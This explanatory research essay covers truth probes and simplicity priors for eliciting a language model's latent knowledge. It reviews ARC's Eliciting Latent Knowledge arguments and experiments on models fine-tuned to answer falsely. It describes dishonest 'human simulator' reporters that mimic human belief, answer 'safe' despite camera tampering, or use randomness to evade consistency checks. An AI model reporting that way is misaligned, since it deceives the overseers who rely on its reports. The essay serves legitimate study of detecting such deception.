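Here f is the full set of outputs that a probe gives for the dataset. P specifies the architecture and the strength of the weight decay, which determine how probable each set of outputs is before seeing any labels. The integral multiplies that probability by the probability of the labels given f and sums over every possible f. It is small for a family that is too rigid, because the outputs seldom match the labels. It is also small for a family that is too flexible, which can match the labels but spreads its prior probability over a huge number of other outputs. The integral is intractable for neural probes, so Immer and colleagues approximated it using the region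 around the best weights. For each language model, they kept the family with the highest evidence.

They tested the method on 28 tasks, including identifying parts of speech and tenses in six languages and answering yes/no questions about English passages. The probes were linear or had one or two hidden layers. Some earlier studies had found that random vectors did as well as the activations of trained models, even though random vectors contain no linguistic information. When scored by evidence, random vectors never beat the trained models. The best probe for random vectors was always linear, probably because it could do no better than predict the most common label.

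For trained models, the best probe on word-level tasks usually had at least one hidden layer. A prior based on the number of weights would have given these probes little weight, but the evidence favoured them because they explained the labels much better. On two of the sentence-level tasks, a linear probe was best for every model, but the evidence was barely higher than for random vectors, so those probes may have learned little. Linear probes could also overfit if the weight decay was too weak. When each weight had its own penalty, the fitting procedure effectively set a whole group of weights to zero, so two probes that each have 4,096 weights might differ in how many they use.

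Immer and colleagues built their method to compare activations and probe families for one labelled task, and it can't distinguish belief from human opinion. B and H are both linear probes on the same activations, so they belong to the same family and contribute to the same integral, which gives one number for the whole family. Immer and colleagues also state that they assume nothing about which features are right for a task. Their comparison treats all pairs of model and probe family as equally likely in advance, so adding a 2^(−L) prior would penalise complexity twice.

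The evidence also depends heavily on the prior over weights. *Scalable Bayesian Inference in the Era of Deep Learning* (2024) warns that if this prior is very vague, small changes to its settings can greatly change the evidence but hardly affect the predictions. For example, if the labels determine a probe's weights along 50 directions, doubling the width of the prior halves the Occam factor once for each direction, a penalty of 50 bits. *Scalable Simulation-Based Model Inference with Test-Time Complexity Control* (2026) adds that the prior implicitly defines what counts as complex, and that this definition may not suit the task. High evidence also doesn't guarantee accuracy on new statements. Lotfi and colleagues found that the two can be negatively correlated.

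### The coding language

Grünwald warns that a hypothesis can have a long description in one code and a short one in another. The invariance theorem limits this problem for general-purpose programming languages. The shortest programs for the same data in any two such languages differ in length by at most a constant, however long the data are. But the constant may be hundreds of bits, and a 10-bit difference is enough for odds of 1,024 to 1. Grünwald therefore says the theorem offers little help with small samples.

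The length of a probe's description depends on the language used to write it. Listing 4,096 weights at 16 bits each takes 65,536 bits, but "run CCS on this dataset with seed 3" describes a probe in a few hundred if the reader has the dataset and the code. The length depends on the probe's weights in the first language and on how easily someone can describe its training in the second. A third language could give a one-bit name to whichever probe its designer preferred. People should therefore choose the language before they know which candidates it favours.

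Later versions of MDL remove much of this arbitrariness. They assign a complexity to a whole family of hypotheses, roughly the logarithm of the number of members that one could distinguish using the data. Grünwald explains that, for large samples, this is like giving every distinguishable member a description of the same length. B and H belong to the same family of linear probes, so neither would have an advantage under this approach.

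Grünwald also rejects the claim that simple hypotheses are more likely to be true. Preferring them is a good strategy when data are scarce, because complicated hypotheses tend to overfit. BMA makes a stronger assumption, that 2^(−L) is proportional to the probability that a candidate is the right one. Held-out labels already guard against overfitting, so a simplicity prior over trained probes needs another justification, such as a reason to expect the belief feature to have a short description.

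### Simplicity and salience

A simple feature has a short description, while a salient feature is prominent in the activations. *Cluster-norm* defines a salient feature as a direction with high variance and shows that the CCS penalties favour such directions. *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* likewise concludes that methods without labels seem to find the most prominent feature, but neither result is about description length.

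Features that a network has learned equally well can differ greatly in salience, meaning how much of the variance in its activations they account for. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment that trained a small network to report two features of its input. In the original version, from *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024), the easy feature was the value of a single input, and the hard one was whether the sum of four inputs was odd. The network learned both perfectly, and its final layer read both off linearly. Yet the easy feature accounted for over 50% of the variance in the activations just before that layer, and the hard one for only about 5%. The gap narrowed when the network learned the hard feature first, so salience partly depends on the order of learning.

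The relative prior weight of the two features depends on how simplicity is measured. If the measure is the number of weights in the final readout, the features get equal prior weight. If the prior is proportional to variance, it favors the easy feature by about 10 to 1, only slightly more than the effect of one correct label on a disputed statement. A prior based on program length would also favor the easy feature, because computing the hard one from the raw inputs takes a longer program. A Gaussian prior on readout weights for unscaled activations mixes simplicity with salience, because a feature with ten times the variance can produce the same scores with a tenth of the squared weights.

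Salience also changes from layer to layer. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* compares a general truth direction with one that classifies affirmative statements correctly but reverses true and false for negated ones. At layer 7 of Llama-3.1-8B, the general direction accounted for about 10% of the truth-related variance and the other for 38%. At layer 12 each accounted for about 33%, and by the middle layers the general direction accounted for more than the other. A Gaussian prior on unscaled activations could therefore favour one direction at layer 7 and the other a few layers later.

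Preprocessing can change salience too. In *Cluster-norm*, researchers added one of two irrelevant words to the end of each prompt about a film review. CCS mostly found the irrelevant word, and its accuracy on whether the review was positive was 0.53. Grouping similar prompts and normalising each group separately before training raised accuracy to 0.77, with the same language model and the same number of probe weights. The method removes distracting features, but it doesn't distinguish what a model knows from what it represents a simulated person as knowing.

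## Does a simplicity prior favour the human-simulator feature?

A simplicity prior helps find the model's beliefs only if the belief feature has a shorter description than the human-simulator feature. In 2021, Christiano and colleagues gave a reason to expect this. A human simulator has to contain a person's model of how the world works, a procedure for reasoning with it, and a way to extract the video from the predictor. A direct translator only has to specify how the predictor represents each human concept. If a reporter has to answer just one question, such as which locations contain diamonds, the translator needs only a few concepts, while the simulator still needs the whole human model.

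*Eliciting Latent Knowledge* assumes that the labels contain no mistakes, so the human simulator and the direct translator fit equally well, and the choice between them depends on a penalty added to the training loss. If the loss is a negative log-likelihood, adding a penalty λR has the same effect as a prior weight proportional to e^(−λR). Each penalty the report considers can therefore also serve as a prior for BMA.

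### When translation outgrows the human model

The direct translator's length depends on the predictor, while the human simulator's length depends on how complicated human thinking is, which doesn't change when someone builds a larger predictor. Suppose the predictor represents the world in terms of low-level physics and the question is how many people are in a room. Each extra layer between that representation and human concepts, from rigid bodies to molecules, atoms and fields, makes the rules for recognising a person longer. With enough layers, the translator may be longer than the simulator, even for a single question.

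Christiano and colleagues work through a version of this in the Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die by three rules. The predictor tracks every cell. People see only the number of live cells in each 1,000-by-1,000 block, and they think in terms of objects, such as one that moves diagonally at a steady speed. The direct translator must store the exact pattern of cells that makes up each object, so its length grows in proportion to the number of cells. The human simulator must store only how the objects behave, so its length grows more slowly.

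Suppose the simulator takes 10,000 bits and the translator stores five patterns at one bit per cell. With 100 cells per pattern, the translator takes 500 bits, 9,500 fewer than the simulator. With 10,000 cells per pattern, it takes 50,000 bits. If the simulator's length hardly changes, the prior then favours the simulator by about 40,000 bits, and reversing that would take about 12,600 correct labels on disputed statements. The gap would be smaller if the patterns were regular enough to compress.

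Christiano and colleagues concede that the physics example is not very realistic and can't grow without limit, but they find it plausible that translation is already complicated for existing neural networks. One commenter objected that the simulator should grow too, because if AI assistants help people understand the world, a larger computing budget makes people better informed and so harder to imitate. Christiano agreed that this applies to some extent, but he doubted that the best account people could reach by doing science keeps getting longer. He also often imagined the assistants sharing their parameters with the predictor, so the simulator wouldn't have to describe them again.

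### Penalising computation

Another option is to penalise running time, because the simulator has to work through a whole model of a human to answer even one question, while the translator looks the answer up. The translator's advantage also shrinks as the predictor grows, because a lookup among 10¹³ internal variables may involve checking a great many of them.

But time differs from length because the human simulator keeps doing better the longer it runs. Perfect reasoning from evidence is often infeasible. If the footage shows an encrypted message, for example, no realistic amount of computation will recover the text. The direct translator can reuse the results of the predictor, which has already done much of the reasoning, so its advantage may keep growing as predictors improve.

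Whether this is enough depends on the training questions. If they are easy, the simulator answers them all in a small, fixed amount of time. If they are as hard as breaking encryption, both reporters fail. The questions would have to be hard for someone who sees only the footage and easy for a system that has worked out what happened. Christiano and colleagues could not rule out that such a dataset exists, and they thought this approach much more hopeful than penalising length. They would also accept a weaker result, in which the fastest reporter uses direct translation as one of its steps.

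The effect on BMA depends on how the prior penalises running time. If it uses the logarithm of the running time, a reporter that takes 1,000 times as long loses only 10 bits. Four correct labels on disputed statements would outweigh that penalty, and it would hardly affect a 40,000-bit difference in length.

A related penalty applies to reporters that read variables the predictor computes late. It also counts the reporter's own computation, since otherwise a reporter could read the raw inputs and redo the predictor's computation itself. The human simulator needs the predicted video, which the predictor computes last. The translator can stop earlier, because the predictor has to compute where the diamond is before it can compute what the camera shows. Suppose a robber puts a fake screen in front of the camera and steals the diamond, and the screen rips long after he has gone. The translator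 can report the theft as soon as the predictor has computed it. The simulator can't answer until the predictor reaches the rip, because the rip determines what people will believe.

A more careful robber first tampers with the camera so that it will always show the diamond, then steals the diamond only if nobody can find out. After the tampering, the predictor can compute that people will believe the diamond is safe before it computes whether he takes it. A reporter can save time by answering "safe" as soon as it can establish either that the diamond is safe or that people will think so. This reporter will be wrong whenever the robber succeeds.

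### Comparing predictors and comparing inputs

A direct translator is specific to one predictor. It might test whether variables 38 and 187 are equal, which makes sense only if those variables have the right meanings in that predictor. The human simulator needs only the video, so it works with any predictor that stores video in the same way. Christiano and colleagues therefore consider penalising a reporter by the logarithm of the number of predictors it works with.

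This penalty has a natural interpretation in terms of description length. A translator contains a lot of information about the predictor, so describing the predictor takes fewer bits once the translator is known. Suppose the predictor takes 1,000 kilobits, the translator 300 and the simulator 100. If knowing the translator saves 250 kilobits of the predictor's description, the predictor and translator together take 1,050 kilobits, compared with 1,100 for the predictor and simulator.

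A human simulator can avoid the penalty by storing a description of one predictor and giving nonsense answers for any other. It then works with only that predictor, and a random check before each answer takes little time. The stored description may be short, since a few physical laws can govern a huge number of atoms. If the predictor took only 50 kilobits to describe, the translator could shorten that description by at most 50, so the translator and predictor together would take at least 300 kilobits, compared with 150 for the simulator and predictor. A realistic predictor must also describe human psychology, which takes many more bits, but Christiano and colleagues expect the simulator to help with that part of the description as much as the translator does.

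Other researchers later noticed a simpler trick against ARC's specific algorithm, checking only the predictor's size. To counter it, they suggested measuring how many bits are needed to identify the predictor once the reporter is known. The predictor's size provides almost none of those bits, so the trick would not help.

Another possible penalty could be for inconsistency between a reporter's answers on different inputs. For example, two plans might produce almost the same footage, with obvious tampering in one and hidden tampering in the other. A reporter that mentions tampering only when people could see it looks suspicious, as does one whose answers show an unexplained negative correlation between tampering and a safe diamond. Keeping false answers consistent across many inputs could take more work than answering honestly. Christiano and colleagues compare this to interactive proofs,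 in which a weak verifier can check far more claims by questioning two provers who can't communicate than by questioning one.

However, a dishonest reporter can cancel such correlations if it can identify where people's predictions go wrong. Running the full predictor many times would reveal these errors but take a lot of compute, and a model slightly better than the human one might be enough. If the human model has size N, this intermediate model might have size 2N and the predictor 10¹² × N, so even many runs of the intermediate model would take little compute by comparison. Christiano and colleagues consider this argument far from conclusive and think some consistency check may still give honesty a large advantage.

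### Using the predictor as a random seed

In early 2022, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) offered prizes for better methods and received 197 proposals. ARC's *ELK prize results* sorts most of them into families and gives a counterexample to each. One family starts from two worlds with identical footage. In one, the diamond is safe, and in the other, someone has stolen it and hacked the camera. Only the direct translator answers differently in the two worlds. This suggests rewarding reporters whose answers depend on the predictor's internal state or are hard to predict from the footage.

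A dishonest reporter can earn the same reward by using the predictor's state as a random seed, an arbitrary value that starts a random number generator. It works out which situations a person would consider possible given the footage, then uses the seed to pick one. Suppose a person would put the probability of tampering at 50%, and tampering occurs half the time. The reporter then answers "tampered" in half of the cases, so its answers are as hard to predict from the footage as honest ones, but they are correct only half the time.

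Probes face the same problem. If the network's activations differ between the two worlds, many directions unrelated to the diamond will also give different scores. Different scores show that a probe isn't just simulating someone who watches the footage, but they don't show that it measures the network's beliefs.

Another family of proposals trains a series of increasingly complex predictors, each with its own reporter, and penalises the change from each reporter to the next instead of each reporter's full length. The translator may be the shortest reporter for a small predictor, and updating it slightly at each step might then take fewer bits than switching to a human simulator. The Alignment Research Center replies that a predictor may develop a second, quite different way of predicting, such as tracking moving objects in the Game of Life instead of cells. The translator would then need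 a new set of rules all at once, even if the predictor hardly uses the new method yet. Adding a human simulator for the new method could take fewer bits.

### What changes for a probe

All these reporters can do substantial computation of their own, but a linear probe only computes a weighted sum, so it can't model human reasoning itself. Probe H can therefore exist only if the network has already computed what people would believe, and probe B can exist only if the network has computed its own view in a form that a weighted sum can extract. Computing these features adds nothing to either probe's length, because every probe uses the same network.

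Christiano and colleagues discuss reporters that reuse the predictor's model of people, which they think is almost inevitable if the two are trained together. They set this case aside because blocking reuse wouldn't stop a reporter from building its own model of people. A linear probe can't build one, so reuse is the case that matters here.

Most of ARC's penalties then do little to separate B from H. The two probes take the same time to run. Each works with only one network, since a direction that encodes human opinion in one network is usually meaningless in another. A penalty for reading late layers would separate them only if the network computed one feature earlier than the other. Consistency checks can still help, because they depend on the probes' answers.

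### Four cases

The effect of a simplicity prior depends on which of the two features is linearly readable. A feature is linearly readable if a linear probe on some layer can recover it accurately, including on disputed statements.

| Linearly readable | What a simplicity prior does |
|---|---|
| Belief and human opinion | Barely distinguishes B from H |
| Only human opinion | Favours H |
| Only belief | Favours B |
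| Neither | Depends on ARC's original comparison |

If both features are readable, the belief probe B and the human-simulator probe H are weighted sums of the same length. In the simplest version, each feature has its own neuron. Naming one neuron out of 4,096 takes 12 bits and giving its sign takes one more, so each probe takes 13 bits. Christiano and colleagues mention the risk of finding a neuron for "human thinks there is a diamond", and suggest ruling it out by looking at how it relates to other neurons. Description length wouldn't rule it out, because it is the same for both probes. A prior that depends on numerical precision or the scale of the activations can still prefer one probe, but for reasons unrelated to which one reads beliefs.

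Human opinion could be the only readable feature if, for example, the network stores two values for each statement. The first, h, is +1 if people believe the statement and −1 if they reject it. The second, m, is +1 if people are right about it and −1 if they are mistaken. The network's own view is then the product h × m. A linear probe can read h directly, but no weighted sum of h and m, even with an offset, has the same sign as their product in all four combinations.

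A probe with two hidden units can compute the product. On activations of 4,096 numbers, it has about 4,100 more parameters than a linear probe, which adds about 65,600 bits at 16 bits per parameter. Making up that difference would take about 20,700 correct labels on disputed statements. If the list contains only linear probes, B isn't on it and no number of labels will help. Testing on easy statements won't reveal that B is missing, because m is +1 for all of them and the linear probe for h gets every label right.

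Now suppose the roles are swapped, so that only the network's own belief is readable. The network stores its own view b, and what people believe is b × m. H then needs the hidden units, and the same prior favours B by 65,600 bits. This case seems less likely for a model trained mainly on human writing, since predicting what people write often requires knowing what they believe.

A linear probe may also be unable to read either feature. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) describes a predictor that keeps a list of claims in an internal language, with each claim's position depending on what the predictor happens to detect first. A probe with fixed weights can't track a claim whose position changes. Some linear probe might still do well on easy statements by reading something else, such as how plausible a statement sounds. A more powerful reporter would have to either find and interpret the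 right claim or simulate a person, and we can't tell from ARC's examples which takes fewer bits.

Different kinds of statement can fall into different cases within one network. Both features might be readable for claims about capital cities, while only human opinion might be readable for claims about an unfamiliar chemical reaction. A prior that barely affects the weights on the labelled statements could then strongly favour H on the statements where the verdicts matter most.

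### Telling the cases apart

Human opinion is the easier feature to test, because people can say what they believe whether or not they are right. A researcher could survey people about statements that include common misconceptions, and train a linear probe to predict their answers. If the probe also predicts the answers on misconceptions left out of training, human opinion is linearly readable.

The survey could also help to identify H among the existing candidates. Where two probes disagree, the one that matches the respondents' answers is more likely to be tracking their opinion, though the other may also be tracking something other than belief. Some entrants to the Alignment Research Center (ARC) contest similarly proposed to detect human simulators by checking whether a reporter's internal workings help another model to predict human behaviour. ARC replied that a simulator's workings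 could be too obfuscated for any other model to use. A survey avoids this problem because it compares only answers, and training a simple probe without any reward for passing the test doesn't particularly favour evading it.

Testing whether belief is readable requires statements that the model can judge and people can't, with answers that become known later. The researcher would train a linear probe and a small nonlinear probe on some statements and test them on the rest. If both do well, the information is linearly readable. If only the nonlinear probe does well, the network has the information, but a list of only linear candidates will miss it. If both fail, asking the model directly may show whether it knows the answers. A successful probe shows only that the activations contain the information, and the model might not treat it as a belief.

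The wording of the statements needs a separate check. *How High Is 0.6?* tests a classifier that sees only short sequences of words, not the activations. On most truth datasets it was close to chance, which suggests that truth probes read more than wording. But a classifier trained on "larger than" statements got every "smaller than" statement wrong, and one of the published probes got nearly all of them wrong. Failure at one layer is weak evidence that a feature is unreadable, because *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* reports that early layers seem to capture surface features.

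### Christiano and Burns on linear truth

Burns and Christiano discussed the same uncertainty in 2022, in the comments under the essay in which Burns proposed a short list of candidates. Burns predicted that a future language model would represent whether a statement is true even when no human knows, in much the same way as models of the time represented the truth of easier statements. If it did not, he expected better prompting or a small change in training to produce such a representation.

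Burns argued that representing truth helps a model predict text. Suppose the prompt is a series of very hard questions with correct answers. A good model should predict that the next answer will also be correct, and should supply it if it can. To do this, it has to detect that the earlier answers were correct. Burns compared truth to sentiment, which models already represented because it helps them predict what a reviewer will write next.

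Christiano agreed that the problem would be much easier if a linear probe could read truth. He wrote that answering honestly would then be much simpler than almost any of the cheating strategies in the ARC report. He had in mind reporters that calculate which answers would look true, and he thought stricter consistency checks could easily rule out anything less sophisticated. Of the four cases, his simplicity claim is strongest in the one where only belief is readable. If human opinion is readable too, H can copy it without calculating anything, so telling the probes apart depends on the consistency checks.

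He was less sure about knowledge that humans lack. A model might understand something that people don't, yet not represent plain-language claims about it in a very simple form. He argued that the key question is whether reporting the truth is simpler than using the same knowledge to produce whatever answer minimises the training loss. Burns's two steps didn't settle this for him, because a model can represent truth in some sense that is still hard to decode.

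Even so, both were optimistic. Christiano thought the hypothesis was more likely than not to hold, at least for some time after models pass human level. Burns put the chance at about 75 to 80%, mostly because he had allowed for changes in prompting or training, and he wasn't sure how much they disagreed. Both estimates are of the chance that truth will be simple to read, so a prior weight for B would also have to allow for H being just as simple.

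### Later evidence

Burns guessed that the only truth-like features in 2022 language models corresponded very roughly to what a human would say is true. In preliminary experiments, a nonlinear version of CCS performed about as well as the linear one, though less reliably. He suspected this was because models already represented human-level truth almost linearly.

*Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* partly supports the guess, because it describes linear truth as agreement with most of the training examples. It also reports that, with enough training, models acquire a more abstract truth dimension, which emerges more slowly and doesn't depend on particular words. Models trained for longer could therefore differ from the ones Burns had in mind.

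Role-play tests whether the truth feature follows the opinions of whoever the model is imitating. Sturgeon and colleagues prompted Llama 3.3 70B to play historical figures such as Darwin. The model asserted things these people would have believed, but its internal truth scores changed little. Fine-tuning it on 300 in-character answers raised the scores of the characters' false beliefs by only 0.05, on a scale where 0 is the average for false statements and 1 is the average for true ones. More intensive character training raised them by 0.124.

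Together with their probe for what people of a past era would have endorsed, this suggests that the model can represent someone's opinion without treating it as true. That looks more like the case where both features are readable than the case where only human opinion is. But the statements were false beliefs that sound plausible, so the second probe may partly detect plausibility. The experiment also can't separate the model's own view from present-day human opinion, because people today reject the same statements.

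*LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) compares linear probes with probes that have a hidden layer of 256 units. Both kinds predicted how difficult humans find a question about equally well, so this difficulty seems to be linearly encoded. They also did about equally well at predicting whether a model would answer correctly with standard decoding. But when GPT-OSS-20B reasoned at length, the nonlinear probe predicted its correctness with an AUC of 0.76 on one test, compared with 0.64 for the linear probe.

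The result concerns difficulty and success, which are not the same as opinion and belief, but it shows how information about people could remain linear while information about the model's own answers becomes harder to read. A simplicity prior would give almost no weight to the nonlinear probe, even though it performed better. On activations of 4,096 numbers, its hidden layer would add about 17 million bits, while a better fit can save at most about one bit per label compared with a calibrated linear probe. The nonlinear probe was not always better, though. Its performance fell more than the linear probe's when the task was to predict the model's average success rate at high reasoning effort.

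Forecasting comes closer to knowledge that people don't yet have. In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict whether a model's forecasts would be correct. For GLM-4.7-Flash, a linear probe on averaged activations reached an AUC of 0.768, against 0.669 for the model's stated confidence. A probe that also used how activations vary together reached 0.790, so most of the readable signal was linear.

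These probes judge the model's own answer, which is not quite the same as judging whether an arbitrary statement is true. They may also rely on clues that a person could spot. Sarfati and colleagues also tested a forecaster with 8 billion parameters, whose answers were correct 86 to 94% of the time when the news articles in the prompt mentioned the right answer, and only 26 to 33% of the time when they didn't. A careful human reader could also judge whether the articles contained a promising answer. To show that the probe detects knowledge people lack, researchers would need to compare its judgments with those of people who had read the same articles, on questions where the two disagree.

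## What have experiments found?

No published study appears to have applied Bayesian model averaging to a probe for a language model's beliefs and a probe for human opinion. Some of the closest experiments test whether a probe learns the truth or a character's opinion when the two conflict. Others average many probes or many language models, but with weights that aren't posterior probabilities.

### Alice's opinion

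*Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* describes several experiments from 2023 in which label-free probes learned the wrong feature. In one, the language model Chinchilla-70B read film reviews. The prompt introduced Alice as an expert whose answers everyone copies, and after each review it gave her verdict, chosen at random as positive or negative. The researchers then trained CCS probes and two simpler kinds of label-free probe to detect each review's sentiment. All three predicted Alice's verdict accurately but failed to predict the sentiment. T5-FLAN-XXL, a model trained to follow instructions, showed an equally clear effect only when the prompt repeated Alice's opinion several times.

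The researchers point out that these probes, which look like human simulators, may only detect whether two words match. Each text uses "positive" or "negative" in two places, Alice's verdict and the answer that follows it. A probe that only compared those words would be useless on a text in which nobody states an opinion.

Another experiment avoided the matching words. The model had to name the topic of a short text. The prompt described Alice as someone who always gets companies wrong because she dislikes capitalism. It included worked examples of her answers, which were correct except on companies, but not her answer for the final text. The researchers trained 50 CCS probes that differed only in their random starting points. On texts about companies, almost half of the probes predicted the wrong answer that Alice would have given, and most of the rest predicted the right one. The probes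 were generally accurate on all other topics.

This experiment comes closer than the film reviews to a choice between probe B, which tracks the model's beliefs, and probe H, which tracks human opinion. Texts about companies correspond to disputed statements, and texts on other topics to easy ones. If all the trusted labels came from other topics, both groups of probes would fit them about equally well, and an equally weighted average would be close to 0.5 for texts about companies. But that result would be an accident of the random starting points. The two simpler methods mostly gave the right topic, so adding more of their probes would have moved the average towards the correct answer. The experiment also can't distinguish a probe that follows Alice from one that reverses its answer whenever the text is about a company.

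The researchers expect a model to contain many candidate truth-like features, because a model that predicts internet text would benefit from representing the beliefs of political groups, cultures, famous people and believers in various superstitions. Burns had expected only a few. The researchers also found that the wording of the prompt affects which probe the search returns. On questions built around common misconceptions, Chinchilla's label-free probes were more accurate when the prompt told the model to interpret each question literally and avoid common myths.

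### Models trained to answer falsely

In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned eight language models on each of 12 datasets to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name "Alice" and to make a systematic error when it contained "Bob". In addition problems, for example, the models were trained to accept a sum whose first digit is one too high when the prompt contained "Bob", such as 120 + 236 = 456.

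"Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models" trained linear probes on Alice's prompts and tested them on Bob's. In Alice's prompts, the correct answer is also the answer the model has learned to give, so a probe for the truth and a probe for the model's output fit the labels equally well. In Bob's prompts, the two probes disagree wherever Bob is wrong.

Mallen and colleagues score each probe by the share of a gap in AUC that it recovers. A probe scores 0% if it detects the truth no better than a probe trained on Bob's labels in Bob's prompts, and 100% if it matches a probe trained on correct labels in Alice's prompts. The best method recovered 89%. When it was trained only on the easiest quarter of Alice's questions and tested on the hardest quarter of Bob's, it recovered 75%. Its AUC in that test was 0.79, where 0.53 would score 0% and 0.87 would score 100%. A linear probe can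 therefore often detect the truth in a model that is about to output something else, even on questions harder than any in the probe's training set.

Probes on middle layers mostly tracked the truth, while probes on later layers sometimes tracked the model's output. Mallen and colleagues therefore used the earliest layer at which a probe's advantage over guessing reached 95% of its best value on Alice's prompts. BMA does not favor earlier layers, so if a late-layer probe fits Alice's labels slightly better, BMA will give it most of the weight once there are enough labels, even though it may repeat Bob's mistakes.

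Probes trained without labels did worse. On hard questions from Bob, CCS and a method based on principal components (the directions along which the data vary most) each recovered 54% of the gap after training on Alice's easy questions. After training on all the data, including Bob's prompts, CCS recovered 15% and the principal-components method 36%. This is discouraging because the main attraction of these methods is that they can learn from questions nobody can label. In their favour, they rarely followed the model's output.

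Bob's errors are arbitrary rules, quite unlike human misconceptions, and fine-tuning on Alice's correct answers put strong pressure on the models to represent the truth. Still, quirky models would be a good test of BMA. Someone could train one probe for the truth and one for Bob's answers, compute their posterior weights from easy questions, and see which probe the average agrees with on hard ones.

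### Averaging a probe with the model's answer

The simplest average in this literature has two members. Liu, Casper and colleagues (2023), in *Cognitive Dissonance*, combined a supervised linear probe with the probability that the language model itself gives to an answer:

p(answer) = λ p_probe(answer) + (1 − λ) p_model(answer)

The experiments used GPT2-XL and GPT-J, which are now old models, and three datasets, which contained yes-no questions, science exam questions and factual claims. The value of λ was chosen for each dataset using 500 labelled examples.

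The average beat the probe alone in four of the six combinations of model and dataset. The largest gain was from 88.6% to 90.5%, for GPT-J on science questions. GPT2-XL improved from 78.8% to 79.7% on the same dataset, and the other two gains were 0.2 and 0.3 percentage points.

This average has the same form as BMA with two candidates, but its weights come from testing different mixtures, so they don't have to concentrate on one candidate as labels accumulate. The average helped because the probe and the model gave probabilities near 0.5 on different questions, and where one did, the other was often confident and right. The two rarely contradicted each other confidently except on the factual claims, where the probe was confidently right in many cases and confidently wrong in many others. The gains therefore give little reason to expect an average to settle a case like the vault, where both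 candidates are confident and only one is right.

### Two ways to weight hundreds of probes

In the most direct test of averaging truth probes, from February 2026, Canavan and colleagues built ensembles of 128 or 256 linear probes, mostly on Llama 3.1 8B. They hoped that if label-free methods found several prominent features, at least one would be truth. Some ensembles used random directions, and others used the leading principal components of the difference between the activations for a "true" answer and a "false" one. Each ensemble's score was a weighted sum of its probes' scores, with weights from one of two rules.

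Consensus weighting uses no labels. It adds the probes one at a time and gives each new probe a weight of 1 if it agrees with the current ensemble on more than half of the training examples. Otherwise the weight is −1, which reverses the probe's classifications so that the probes don't cancel out. All the weights have the same size, but a probe whose scores vary more has a larger effect on the sum. A random direction has a small component along every feature, and prominent features account for most of the variation in its scores. Random probes that agree therefore mostly agree about whichever feature is most prominent.

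Principal components behave differently under this rule because their scores are uncorrelated on the training examples by construction. A new component may therefore agree with the ensemble on close to half of the examples, which makes its sign almost arbitrary. The sign of the whole ensemble is also undetermined. For methods without labels, Canavan and colleagues chose the orientation with the higher AUC, so their results assume that someone can tell which orientation is correct.

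The other rule, which could be called easy-set weighting, uses labelled statements about which of two numbers is larger. If probe k has an AUC of Aₖ on these statements, its weight is a softmax with a temperature of 0.1:

wₖ = exp[(Aₖ − 0.5)/0.1] / Σⱼ exp[(Aⱼ − 0.5)/0.1]

The temperature controls how strongly the weights favour the better probes. At a temperature of 0.1, a probe with an AUC of 0.9 gets exp(0.3/0.1) = e³, or about 20, times the weight of one with an AUC of 0.6. A perfect probe gets e⁵, or about 148, times the weight of one that performs at chance. Softmax weights are never negative, so a probe that ranks every pair of statements backwards gets almost no weight unless someone reverses its scores first.

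Unlike Bayesian weights, these don't concentrate further on the best probe as labels are added. An AUC is an average over the labelled examples, so more labels make it more precise but not larger. Two probes with AUCs of 0.95 and 0.94 get easy-set odds of 1.1 to 1 however many labels there are, whereas BMA's odds for the same gap in accuracy keep growing with the number of labels. But the easy-set odds depend heavily on the temperature, which the researcher chooses. At a temperature of 0.01 instead of 0.1, AUCs of 0.9 and 0.6 would give odds of about 10 trillion to 1.

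If one probe out of 128 has an AUC of 0.9 and the others have 0.6, odds of 20 to 1 over each of the others give it only 14% of the weight. But if the probes' scores are uncorrelated and have equal variance, it still accounts for about three quarters of the variation in the ensemble's score. This is because each probe's share of the variance is proportional to its squared weight, and variations in the other 127 scores partly cancel out.

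Adding scores also differs from averaging probabilities. Suppose three equally weighted probes give a statement scores of 2, 2 and −10. The scores sum to −6, so the verdict is "false". A sigmoid turns the same scores into probabilities of 0.88, 0.88 and almost zero, which average 0.59, so the verdict is "true". One extreme score can outweigh all the others in these ensembles, whereas in BMA a probe with a small weight has little effect however extreme its output is.

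### A professor's opinion

In the main experiment, the model saw two solutions to a school mathematics problem, one correct and one incorrect, and had to judge whether the first was better. The altered prompt added that the writer was unsure but that a professor had given a particular answer. The professor's answer matched one of the two solutions at random, so it was right half the time.

Easy-set weighting should have an advantage here because the number comparisons don't mention a professor. A probe that only follows the professor should have an AUC near 0.5 on them and get little weight. But number comparisons are a narrow test of truth, and *How High Is 0.6?* found that a probe trained on one kind of comparison can get the opposite kind backwards.

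The professor's opinion lowered the accuracy of most methods by more than 10 percentage points. Canavan and colleagues tested prompting, single probes and ensembles, and none handled the distracting features reliably. For example, a method that judges 80% of the pairs correctly without the professor would fall to 70% if it followed the professor on a third of the pairs and judged the rest as before. Less prominent distractions had smaller effects. Altering the punctuation of one solution changed most methods' accuracy by less than 5 points, and altering its tense changed most by less than 2.

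A probe can lose accuracy without having switched from tracking the model's belief to tracking the professor's opinion. Professors are usually right about school mathematics, so the model's belief may have shifted towards the professor's answer, in which case even a perfect belief probe would lose accuracy. To separate these explanations, a researcher would need evidence about the model's belief, such as the answer it gives when it can work through the problem.

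Canavan and colleagues also rescaled every probe so that its scores had a variance of 1 on the training set. This made the results worse, even though it stops the most prominent directions from dominating the sum, and the professor's opinion seemed to be one of them. The results probably got worse because many of the directions contain mostly noise, which rescaling amplifies. The normalisation method from *Cluster-norm*, which had reduced the influence of irrelevant words on CCS, didn't appreciably reduce the influence of the professor's opinion on CCS or on a single principal component.

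### Factual correctness and political values

The ensembles partly succeeded on statements from the fact-checking website PolitiFact. Each statement had two uncorrelated labels, one for factual correctness and one for political leaning. With a prompt about political leaning, every method's answers matched the leaning labels better than the correctness labels. Every method except the ensembles of principal components still matched the leaning labels better when the prompt was about factual correctness.

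This is some evidence that averaging can help. If political leaning is the most prominent feature, a single principal component may find only that, while a sum of many components can also include weaker features. But the ensembles could track correctness more than leaning without being very accurate. The result also didn't hold on another dataset, where the prompt asked whether comments on news articles were sexually explicit. There, the answers of every probe-based method, including these ensembles, matched the toxicity labels about as well as the explicitness labels, or better.

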